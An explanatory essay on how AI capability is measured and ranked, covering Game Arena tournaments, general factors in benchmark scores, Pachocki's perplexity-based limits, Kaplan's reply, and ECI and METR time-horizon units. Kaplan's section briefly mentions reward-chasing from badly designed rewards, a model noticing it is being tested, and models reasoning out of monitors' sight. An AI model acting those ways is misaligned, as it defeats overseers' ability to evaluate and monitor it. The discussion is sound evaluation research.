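Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena with Google DeepMind in August 2025, beginning with a chess exhibition between eight language models. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* describes a knockout in which each match had up to four games and the first model to reach 2.5 points advanced. The models received the position as text, with no help from a chess engine and no check on whether their moves were legal. Chessdom reports that OpenAI's o3 won.

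A short knockout is a poor way to find the best player. If drawn games are ignored, a model rated 100 points below its opponent wins such a match outright about 14 percent of the time and ties it another 32 percent. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* calls the knockout an exhibition and says the real ranking will come from an all-play-all contest in which every pair plays over a hundred matches.

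In February 2026, Game Arena added poker and Werewolf. In Werewolf, a majority of villagers, who don't know one another's roles, must identify a few werewolves, who know each other's roles, by talking and voting, according to Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026). Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* credits its leading models with spotting contradictions between what players claimed and how they voted. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash then led all the rankings, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*.

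The contest has since grown. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 147,015 matches between 39 models from four American companies. The ten games are chess, checkers, Four in a Row, dots and boxes, Lines of Action, poker, bargaining, Dark Hex (a board game with hidden moves), and two team games, one based on word clues and the other on collecting coins. Werewolf isn't among them. Unlike the players in ARC-AGI-3, these models mostly play games that people have written about for decades.

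In many games, each pair plays again with the seats swapped so that neither model gains from moving first. A poker match lasts 100 hands, which the organisers deal twice with the cards exchanged. Pairs whose order is still uncertain play more matches, and lopsided pairs stop early, which reduced the cost from a projected $3.8 million to $1.4 million. The organisers reduce every match to a win, draw or loss, give each game the same total weight, and estimate one Bradley–Terry strength per model from all the results together.

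Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the combined list with 424 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 361, Claude Fable 5.2 with 356 and GPT-6 Astra with 313. GPT-6 Luna is last with 78. Carbon's 63-point lead over Argon means an expected score of about 59 percent when the two play each other. Google owns Kaggle and its models hold the first two places, so an independent replication would be useful. The rules of the games leave less room for favouritism than human judges would, but there is more room for it in the choice and weighting of games. Plomecka and colleagues tried six other ways of combining the results, and each kept at least four of the same top five.

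The order changes much more from one game to another, as a few models' ranks among the 39 show.

| Model | All ten games | Chess | Checkers | Dots and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 26 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | 13 | 27 | 23 |
| Grok 4.6 | 20 | 21 | 34 | 14 |

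Across all 39 models, the rank correlation between chess and checkers is about 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. That is a clear correlation, but a weak one for two games that share a board and reward the same kind of looking ahead. The very best models do well at nearly everything, but below them, a model's rank in one game is only a rough guide to its rank in another.

In an earlier release of the list, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were 4 points apart, which predicts an almost even contest. But Sol won 54 of their 68 games of chess, Opus 5 won their match-up in every other pure board game, and Sol came out ahead in poker and bargaining. Effort may explain some of this, since Opus 5 wrote roughly two to three times as much reasoning per turn as Sol in the board games it won, and Sol wrote about twice as much as Opus 5 in poker and bargaining.

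The top models also differ in effort, which complicates their ranking. In chess, Gemini 4 Carbon used about seven times as much text per turn as Claude Fable 5.2. Plomecka and colleagues publish costs next to the ratings, and Carbon averages about 28 cents a turn, compared with 7 cents for Argon. Comparing models at equal cost would require a different list. Plomecka and colleagues concede that their method assumes a single strength that carries over from game to game, and that the ratings depend on which models and games they included.

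Smaller contests in 2026 are harder to learn from. Root.cz's *Battle Royale AI modelov* describes 30 last-one-standing fights between 11 models. Grok 4.1 won most often, while GPT-5.4 eliminated the most opponents but won only twice. The article takes this as proof that aggression isn't enough, but the average was fewer than three wins per model, so two is not far below average. dev.fun (2026) announced a much bigger poker contest, with more than 30,000 registered agents and 1.2 million hands in the first week. In its open division, entrants choose their own model, memory and poker software, so a win can't be credited to the language model. A second division gives every entrant the same model, so entrants compete on the harnesses they build.

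## Deciding whether one number will do

Kaggle's combined list gives each model a single strength and uses it to predict results in ten different games. Psychologists have made a similar assumption about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, explains the pattern. If something similar is true of AI models, one number can summarise their abilities fairly well.

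### How to extract a general factor

Suppose four agents take three tests and get these invented marks.

| Agent | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 30 | 50 | 50 | 43.3 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 50 | 43.3 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 30 | 43.3 |

The mean mark on every test is 50. We first calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, on a scale where 1 means that the marks rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relation. For tests 1 and 2, we multiply each agent's distance from the mean on one test by its distance on the other and add up the results. A contributes 20 × 20 = 400. The others contribute nothing, because each is average on at least one of the two tests. The squared distances on each test add up to 800, so the correlation is 400/800, or 0.5. The other two pairs give the same result.

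The second step, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the tests, called the first component, that keeps as much of the difference between agents as possible. Here the tests all correlate equally, so they get equal weights and the first component amounts to the average. The squared distances from 50 over all twelve marks add up to 2,400. If each mark were replaced with that agent's average, the total would be 1,600, so the first component accounts for two thirds of the variance.

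The average correctly ranks A first. But it gives B, C and D the same number even though each has a different weakness, so it can't help anyone choose among them. Those weaknesses make up the missing third of the variance.

A first component's share also depends on how many tests there are. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. When r is 0.5, the share is 67 percent for three tests, 55 percent for ten and 51 percent for forty. Even unrelated tests give a share of 1/k, so a share of 25 percent on four tests would mean there is no general factor.

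### What the factor is in people and animals

In people, the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance, according to the review of human evidence in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Sets of tests that psychologists put together independently give general factors that correlate above 0.95. The factor also predicts school results, job performance and health.

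Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. Some think it has a common cause. Spearman suggested a kind of mental energy, Arthur Jensen the speed or efficiency of the brain, and others a particular network of brain regions.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson offered an explanation that requires no such cause. Suppose a mind has 1,000 small, independent skills, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about 250 of the 500 skills each uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. With ten such tests, the first component accounts for 55 percent of the variance, which is well within the human range, even though this imaginary mind has no general ability. Process overlap theory, a newer version of the idea, also explains *g* by the processes that different tests share.

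Abilities may also strengthen one another. A child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier, so two abilities that began independently end up correlated. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a theory of this kind, called mutualism, in 2006.

All these theories predict positive correlations, so finding such correlations can't show which theory is right. Which one is right matters a lot for predicting performance on an unusual task, though hardly at all to an employer predicting an applicant's score on another test of the usual kind. A common cause should help on the unusual task too, while an overlap between familiar tests might not extend to it.

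Researchers have looked for *g* in animals as well. Krakauer cites 2003 evidence of it in mice, and a later debate about whether it exists across many species. The difficulties Macphail raised about comparing species apply here too. A hungry, confident mouse may do better in every maze than a frightened one, which would produce a general factor with little to do with intellect.

A general factor describes differences within the group that took the tests. Finding one among mice doesn't place mice and rats on a common scale, and finding one among people doesn't do so for people and language models.

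### General factors in AI models

Researchers look for a general factor in AI as they do in people, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the mental tests. Krakauer reports that in 2024 Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for about 66 percent of the variance in 591 language models' scores on 12 benchmarks. They preferred to call it achievement, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than an ability to solve new problems.

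Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. They then gave ten models tests that psychologists use to examine particular mental abilities in people. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and loses marks for reopening a box it should have ruled out. People scored about 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record, but several scored near zero on the hard version when the boxes appeared only as a picture. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when text accompanied the picture.

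Only 11 people took that test, and the size of the gap is out of date because newer models have replaced the ones tested. The kinds of mistake are more interesting, because people mostly had trouble remembering, while the models had trouble using information in front of them. A person and a model could therefore get the same total for different reasons, even though the benchmarks show a clear general factor among models.

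The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by fitting a statistical model to the results. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the underlying data, in which the first component accounts for about half the variance and gives positive weight to every benchmark listed, from science questions to programming.

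Models score high on the second component if they are good at using a computer to carry out long tasks but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. The component is barely larger than random data would produce, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding and computer work, which makes it easier to believe.

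The half-and-half result depends partly on estimates, because no model has been tested on every benchmark. Epoch AI filled in each missing score using the most similar cases in the data. This method is standard, but it may make scores look more alike than they are and so enlarge the first component.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer's own analysis tests whether the general factor among AI models has changed over time. It uses four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding, and groups 22 models by release date.

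| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first all trained ever larger models on more text, and then began to specialise. The last period starts with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

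Four models are far too few to support the last figure. Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models to see how large a first component chance could produce. With seven models, about one shuffle in twenty gave a share of 64 percent or more. With four, chance can produce even larger shares, so 64 percent rules out almost nothing. Krakauer concedes that the data can't confirm a second factor.

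A second comparison, which adds a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, is a little stronger. The share fell from 92 percent among seven models in the second period to 77 percent among seven in the third. Both figures are well above what shuffling produces, which shows that each period had a general factor, but the difference between two groups of seven could still be luck. Scores also bunch together as models approach full marks on a benchmark, which can weaken correlations even if the models' abilities haven't changed.

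Newer models are better at nearly everything, which by itself would make scores on all the benchmarks rise together. When Krakauer removed the average rise over time from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance among 19 models fell from 90 to 77 percent, so most of the general factor remained. A model that is unusually good at mathematics for its release date also tends to be unusually good at the other subjects.

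Krakauer also argues that progress on one ability now partly trades off against progress on others. After removing the first component, most of the remaining correlations between the five benchmarks are negative, with an average of −0.24. This is weak evidence, because arithmetic alone would produce about the same figure. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. Each model's remainders must then add up to roughly zero, so a high one on one benchmark has to be offset by low ones elsewhere. With five benchmarks that vary about equally, the average correlation between remainders must be near −0.25. In the example with four agents and three tests it is −0.5, though none of those agents gave up one skill to gain another.

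### Two worlds with the same scores

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why AI models have a general factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers do all of that work.

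Some AI systems have been good at only one task, and others at many. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early language models, trained only to predict text from the internet, beat specialised programs at many language tasks that nobody had trained them for.

Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in coding apparently didn't also make Claude good at advanced mathematics. The large sums that developers spend on specialised training data are somewhat better evidence, because much of that money would be wasted in a deep world. But what a model learns from specialised data might still carry over to other tasks.

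To tell the worlds apart, Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure models haven't trained on it, and checking whether the general factor predicts the results. One obstacle is that outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual. Another is that people pay more attention to benchmarks the best models fail, which would make the general factor look weaker than it is.

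ARC-AGI-3 came fairly close to such a test. The first models tested scored below 1 percent despite doing well on almost everything else, which seemed to fit the contingent world. But the harness may have lowered those scores, and the later models that got nearly full marks may have trained on similar games.

An experiment would be a cleaner test. A developer could take two copies of one model, train only one of them much further in, say, chemistry, and then compare them on law, chess and poetry. Large gains in all three would favour the deep reading. Developers are much better placed to do this than outsiders, who can only study correlations across finished models.

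How far a single score can be trusted depends on which reading is right. If the deep reading is right, a model's score would predict how well it does at a job nobody has tried it on, but if the contingent reading is right, the score would be a good summary only of tasks that developers have already worked on.

### Reporting a profile instead

A tester who doesn't trust a single number can report several. Psychologists already do this for people, using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges abilities in a hierarchy. At the top is *g*, in the middle are broad abilities such as acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems, and at the bottom are narrow skills. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues based a definition of artificial general intelligence on this theory. Krakauer summarises the definition as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated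 adult.

B, C and D in the earlier example have identical averages, but a profile would distinguish them. It would also help an employer, who usually needs two or three particular abilities rather than general ability.

Anyone deciding whether a system counts as generally intelligent still needs a rule for turning its profile of abilities into a yes or no. If the system must reach the adult level on every broad ability, one serious weakness rules it out, however strong it is elsewhere. If strengths can make up for weaknesses, the rule is a weighted average again, and the weights are as open to dispute as any others.

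The categories may also fit machines badly, since psychologists derived them from correlations among people. In Krakauer's data on 19 models, once the first component is removed, school arithmetic groups with coding and competition mathematics groups with graduate-level science, whereas a person would naturally put the two kinds of mathematics together. The sample is small and the groupings might differ in other models, but the result is a reason to check the categories before using them on machines.

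A single component still accounts for 77 percent of the differences among models after removing the effect of time. It therefore seems too strong to drop the search for general intelligence, as Krakauer would, and instead describe the dimensions along which people, animals and machines vary. A sensible report would give both an overall score and a profile across those dimensions. The score is enough when one agent is far ahead, but the profile matters more when two agents are close or the task is specialised.

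### Pachocki's case for log-perplexity

Benchmarks measure what a finished model can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring something earlier in a model's development. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge quantity of text. They then use reinforcement learning and other methods to turn it into a useful assistant.

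Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures how badly a language model predicts text it hasn't seen. The tester takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the results. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that is always certain and correct has a loss of zero.

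OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Pachocki, argues that most of an AI model's intelligence comes from training it to predict well. A good predictor is also a good compressor, since it needs to store less when it can guess what comes next. Pachocki argues that later stages of training mostly draw out abilities that pretraining has already created.

The history of OpenAI's models gives this some support. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning (chain of thought). OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing major results. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token, differences that look small compared with the change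 in what the models could do.

Pachocki also argues that benchmarks become less useful as models improve. The tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were mostly useless by the time of GPT-4, because models got nearly everything right. Loss has stayed informative throughout. New abilities also appear that nobody has thought to test, so a measure that doesn't depend on a list of tasks could give a warning that benchmarks would miss.

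On this basis Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not go past a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but can't say which ones. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, the proposal included no first limit or date.

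This is close to a bet on the deep world, since it assumes that progress on one thing brings many abilities with it. Pachocki's evidence is a series of coincidences between losses and abilities that people noticed only afterwards. In the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the two are correlated but asks how much of the correlation reflects everything improving over time. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. If Yudkowsky is right, loss can show that new abilities may be coming but not which ones.

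### What Pachocki concedes

The first of four weaknesses Pachocki lists is that laboratories train and test on different data, so their scores aren't comparable. OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, which was a poor test of what GPT-2 and GPT-3 had learned, so the scores for those models are especially misleading.

Average loss per token also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses are 0.8 and 1.0, so the first looks better only because it uses more tokens. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change in tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

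Microsoft showed that a fair comparison is possible under favourable conditions. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its own model on OpenAI's data and got a loss of 0.819, about the same as the pretrained version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies split text into tokens the same way. For laboratories that split text differently, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which would give the same score to the two models above.

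The second weakness is that nobody cares about predicting text for its own sake. The third is that loss ignores everything that happens after pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning, which Pachocki agrees has increased capabilities drastically. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but, as Mowshowitz points out, have nearly the same loss, so judging by loss alone would suggest that OpenAI made almost no progress in that time.

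The fourth is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Some text is impossible to predict, so the loss can't fall to zero, and improvements near the minimum may mean more than equal improvements further up. If the minimum were 0.60, a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove about a fifth of the remaining avoidable loss, as would a fall four times as large, from 0.99 to 0.91.

The pace of improvement is hard to interpret for similar reasons. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The ECI didn't speed up nearly as much, so we can't conclude that OpenAI's models became smarter seven times as fast.

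### Kaplan's reply

In return, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own losses on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is the gap Pachocki had already conceded, and Kaplan used OpenAI's own models to show how wide it is. The figures are in a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

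| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is clearly the best of the four at predicting text, yet its capability score is 12 points below o3's. The main reason is that o1 and o3 had a great deal of reinforcement learning, which taught them to reason at length. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the agreement would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Three generations of Claude Sonnet show the same thing without a reversal. Versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. (Anthropic measures loss on different data and in different units, so 0.279 can't be compared with OpenAI's figures.)

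Anthropic's index is private, but its scores are close to those Epoch AI publishes, 142.67 for o1 and 147.06 for o3, so the choice of index probably doesn't favour Anthropic's argument. The reversal would hold even if the scores were off by several points.

The reversal shows that loss can't rank finished models, but it doesn't refute Pachocki's claim that loss measures the raw material. GPT-4.5 might well have beaten o3 if OpenAI had given it the same reinforcement learning, and a limit based on loss would be meant to catch that possibility in advance. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan himself says that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper one. The missing upper bound is the serious problem for a limit meant to keep dangerous abilities out of reach.

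The best evidence for Pachocki's view comes from Kaplan's own data, which cover the 2026 Claude models for which 机器之心 gives both numbers. Anthropic has not released three of these models.

| Claude model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
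| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Among these models, all from Anthropic and from a single year, the one with the lower loss has the higher score in 20 of the 21 possible pairs. Anthropic was presumably improving the rest of its training during the same months, so lower loss may not fully explain the higher scores. Loss no longer ranks models reliably when the training method changes, as happened when OpenAI introduced reasoning models.

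Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could easily make the loss look worse than it should. A company that wanted to stay above a limit could raise the loss by changing how it finishes pretraining, or by testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format, and the finished product might be just as good. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so the company would lose almost nothing by doing this. To lower a capability score, it would have to either sell a worse product or lie about it.

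The third is that a limit on pretraining alone might push companies toward smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the larger models misbehaved less, with misbehavior scores from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, since Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice it was being tested. Stronger pretraining carries a risk too, because the model may do more of its reasoning without writing it down, where monitors can't read it.

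Kaplan thinks loss reflects a model's abilities much better than the amount of computing used to train it, which some laws already use. California and New York impose extra duties on developers who train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 stayed below that figure, including some of the most capable models anywhere, because better methods had reduced the computing needed.

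Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score such as the ECI, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had also asked for perplexity "and other measurements", so neither of them wants a limit that depends on one number. They disagree mainly about which number should come first. The ECI, Kaplan's choice, summarises a model well only to the extent that its abilities rise together. By Epoch AI's estimate, the first component accounts for only about half the differences in benchmark scores. A limit based on the index could miss a model that is ordinary overall but exceptionally good at breaking into computers.

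## Stating how large the gap is

A legal limit set at a capability score, or a claim that one model is far ahead of another, is useful only if people know what a point on the scale represents. Each common unit has a definite meaning, though usually a narrower one than "smarter" suggests.

### IQ points and rating points

To make an IQ scale, psychologists give a test to a large sample of people, rank them by score, and assign each rank a number so that the numbers form a bell curve. By convention the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. Someone with an IQ of 115 scored higher than about 84 percent of the population, and someone with 130 scored higher than about 98 percent.

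Equal steps on this scale cover very unequal numbers of people. Going from 100 to 115 takes a person past a third of the population, while going from 130 to 145 takes them past only about one person in fifty. The test can't show whether the two steps are equal amounts of intelligence. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that they are equal by stipulation. If psychologists had reported percentiles, the first step would be 34 points and the second about 2.

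The IQ scale also runs out at the top. An IQ of 200 would mean one person in roughly 76 billion, about nine times the number of people alive. An IQ score can show where a machine would rank among people who took the same test, but once the machine outscores all of them, there are no higher ranks to give it.

An Elo rating point has a more definite meaning, because a lead of about 120 points doubles the odds of winning at any level of play. Lewis accepts that the player strengths behind the ratings form a ratio scale. A player with twice the strength has twice the odds against every opponent, and a player with zero strength would always lose.

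The scale measures winning, however, so the size of a lead depends on what counts as one game. Suppose a player leads by 100 points and wins 64 percent of games, with no draws. If the two play matches to five wins, the better player wins 81 percent of the matches. A rating list based on whole matches would put that player about 250 points ahead, although neither player has changed. Luck shrinks the gap, which is one reason a given lead in skill produces smaller rating gaps in backgammon than in chess.

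### What an ECI point stands for

The Epoch Capabilities Index treats a benchmark much as Elo treats an opponent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind it:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The curve flattens toward both ends, so each of the last few percentage points requires a larger increase in capability than the one before.

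We can calculate capabilities from scores by reversing the formula. The quantity α × (C − D) is the natural logarithm of score/(1 − score). This is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, for a model that scores 88 percent, and ln(0.27/0.73), or about −1, for one that scores 27 percent. If the slope α is 1, the first model is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and the second is one unit below it, so the gap is three units. If the slope is 2, the same scores give a gap of one and a half units, because a steeper benchmark spreads out the scores of models with similar capabilities.

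Nobody knows the slopes and difficulties in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the capabilities, adjusting all the numbers until the formula fit the real scores as closely as possible. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method can still compare two models that share no benchmark if other models' scores link the benchmarks each was tested on.

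The formula fits just as well if someone adds 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubles them all and halves the slopes, so the zero and the unit are conventions. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI's published index sets these two models at 130 and 150, so one original unit equals about 24 points.

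According to Epoch AI, a single ECI value means nothing by itself, but the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Epoch warns that other things we care about may not rise in proportion to ECI. For example, when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Ho and colleagues also offer a more familiar unit, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which was 1.05 of their units. OpenAI's o1-mini was better than GPT-4 by about half that jump. Gaps can also be stated in time. The best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so a model 0.2 units behind the leader was about four months behind.

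A time lag between two models can be measured without assuming that the steps on the scoring scale are equal. The date when a leading model first scored as high as the one behind stays the same however the scale is stretched. But the measured lag depends on when companies release their models. If the leading company withholds its best model for six months, its rivals look closer than they are.

### Hours of human work

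*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon because benchmarks became too easy so quickly that no single one could compare GPT-2 with a modern model. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours.

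For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries every task several times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that it fits to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent. The length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that this model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent but only 27 minutes at 80 percent.

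The hours measure how long a task takes people who are new to the material, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors at tasks taken from METR's code, so a two-hour task in the suite might take an insider twelve minutes. AI agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

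In 2026 models began to exceed the range that the task suite can measure reliably. METR puts the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at just under 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for that estimate. In May METR added a result of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

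Because there are so few long tasks, Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single one could move the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR later corrected an error in its fitting method, which lowered the estimate to 12 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers it to about 7. The human times are also uncertain, since about one contractor in five is off from a task's typical length by more than a factor of three. METR guesses that correcting for this would cut the longest horizons by about 30 percent, though it can't rule out anything from 0 to 60 percent.

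In one of METR's checks, editing the data so that Opus 4.6 never fails a task shorter than 15 minutes lowers its horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though its record is now better. Removing those failures makes the fitted curve of success against task length steeper, so it falls to 50 percent at a shorter task length.

METR can still tell the models apart despite the wide intervals. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls the intervals "egregious", but a METR researcher replies that they mostly reflect uncertainty about the tasks. All the models face the same tasks, so the differences between models are generally significant. Similarly, if two people are measured with the same badly printed tape measure, we can see who is taller even if we doubt both heights. This is a good defence of the ranking, but it gives less support to the size of the gap at the top of the range, where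 the estimate depends on how the stronger model alone does on the handful of longest tasks.

### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

Progress in AI looks like a fairly straight line on a chart of the ECI but curves sharply upward on a chart of time horizons in hours. Lewis argues that the two charts show the same thing with a differently stretched vertical axis, and that neither axis measures capability itself. Measures like these can put models in roughly the right order while distorting the distances between them.

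The time horizons show how much the stretching matters. Lewis uses 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. The earlier, rounded figures in this table come from Lee.

| Model | 50% horizon | Gain over the row above, in minutes | Gain over the row above, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| o1 | 40 minutes | 36 | 3.3 |
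| GPT-5 | 3 hours | 140 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 293 minutes | 113 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 426 | 1.3 |

If capability rises in proportion to minutes, the last step, a single new version of one product, would be a bigger advance (426 minutes) than the whole earlier history of AI, from the first computers to Opus 4.5 (293 minutes). Counted in doublings, the last step is about a tenth as large as the one from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 (1.3 compared with 13.1). Both measures put the models in the same order.

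Lewis admits that Opus 4.6 is a convenient example, because it was above the trend and its horizon is very uncertain. But an exponential curve keeps producing steps that are larger, in minutes, than everything before them, and the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also one of these.

Doublings seem more sensible than minutes because, Lewis suggests, the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. An adult can recall a times-table answer much faster than a child can work it out, but might need weeks with a textbook to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could do quickly. We would hesitate to say that the student is thousands of times better at mathematics than the adult. The share of METR's tasks that a model completes also rises steadily, by about 6 percentage points with each doubling of the horizon. Still, Lewis regards the choice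 between minutes and doublings as partly a matter of taste, since work is often paid by the hour.

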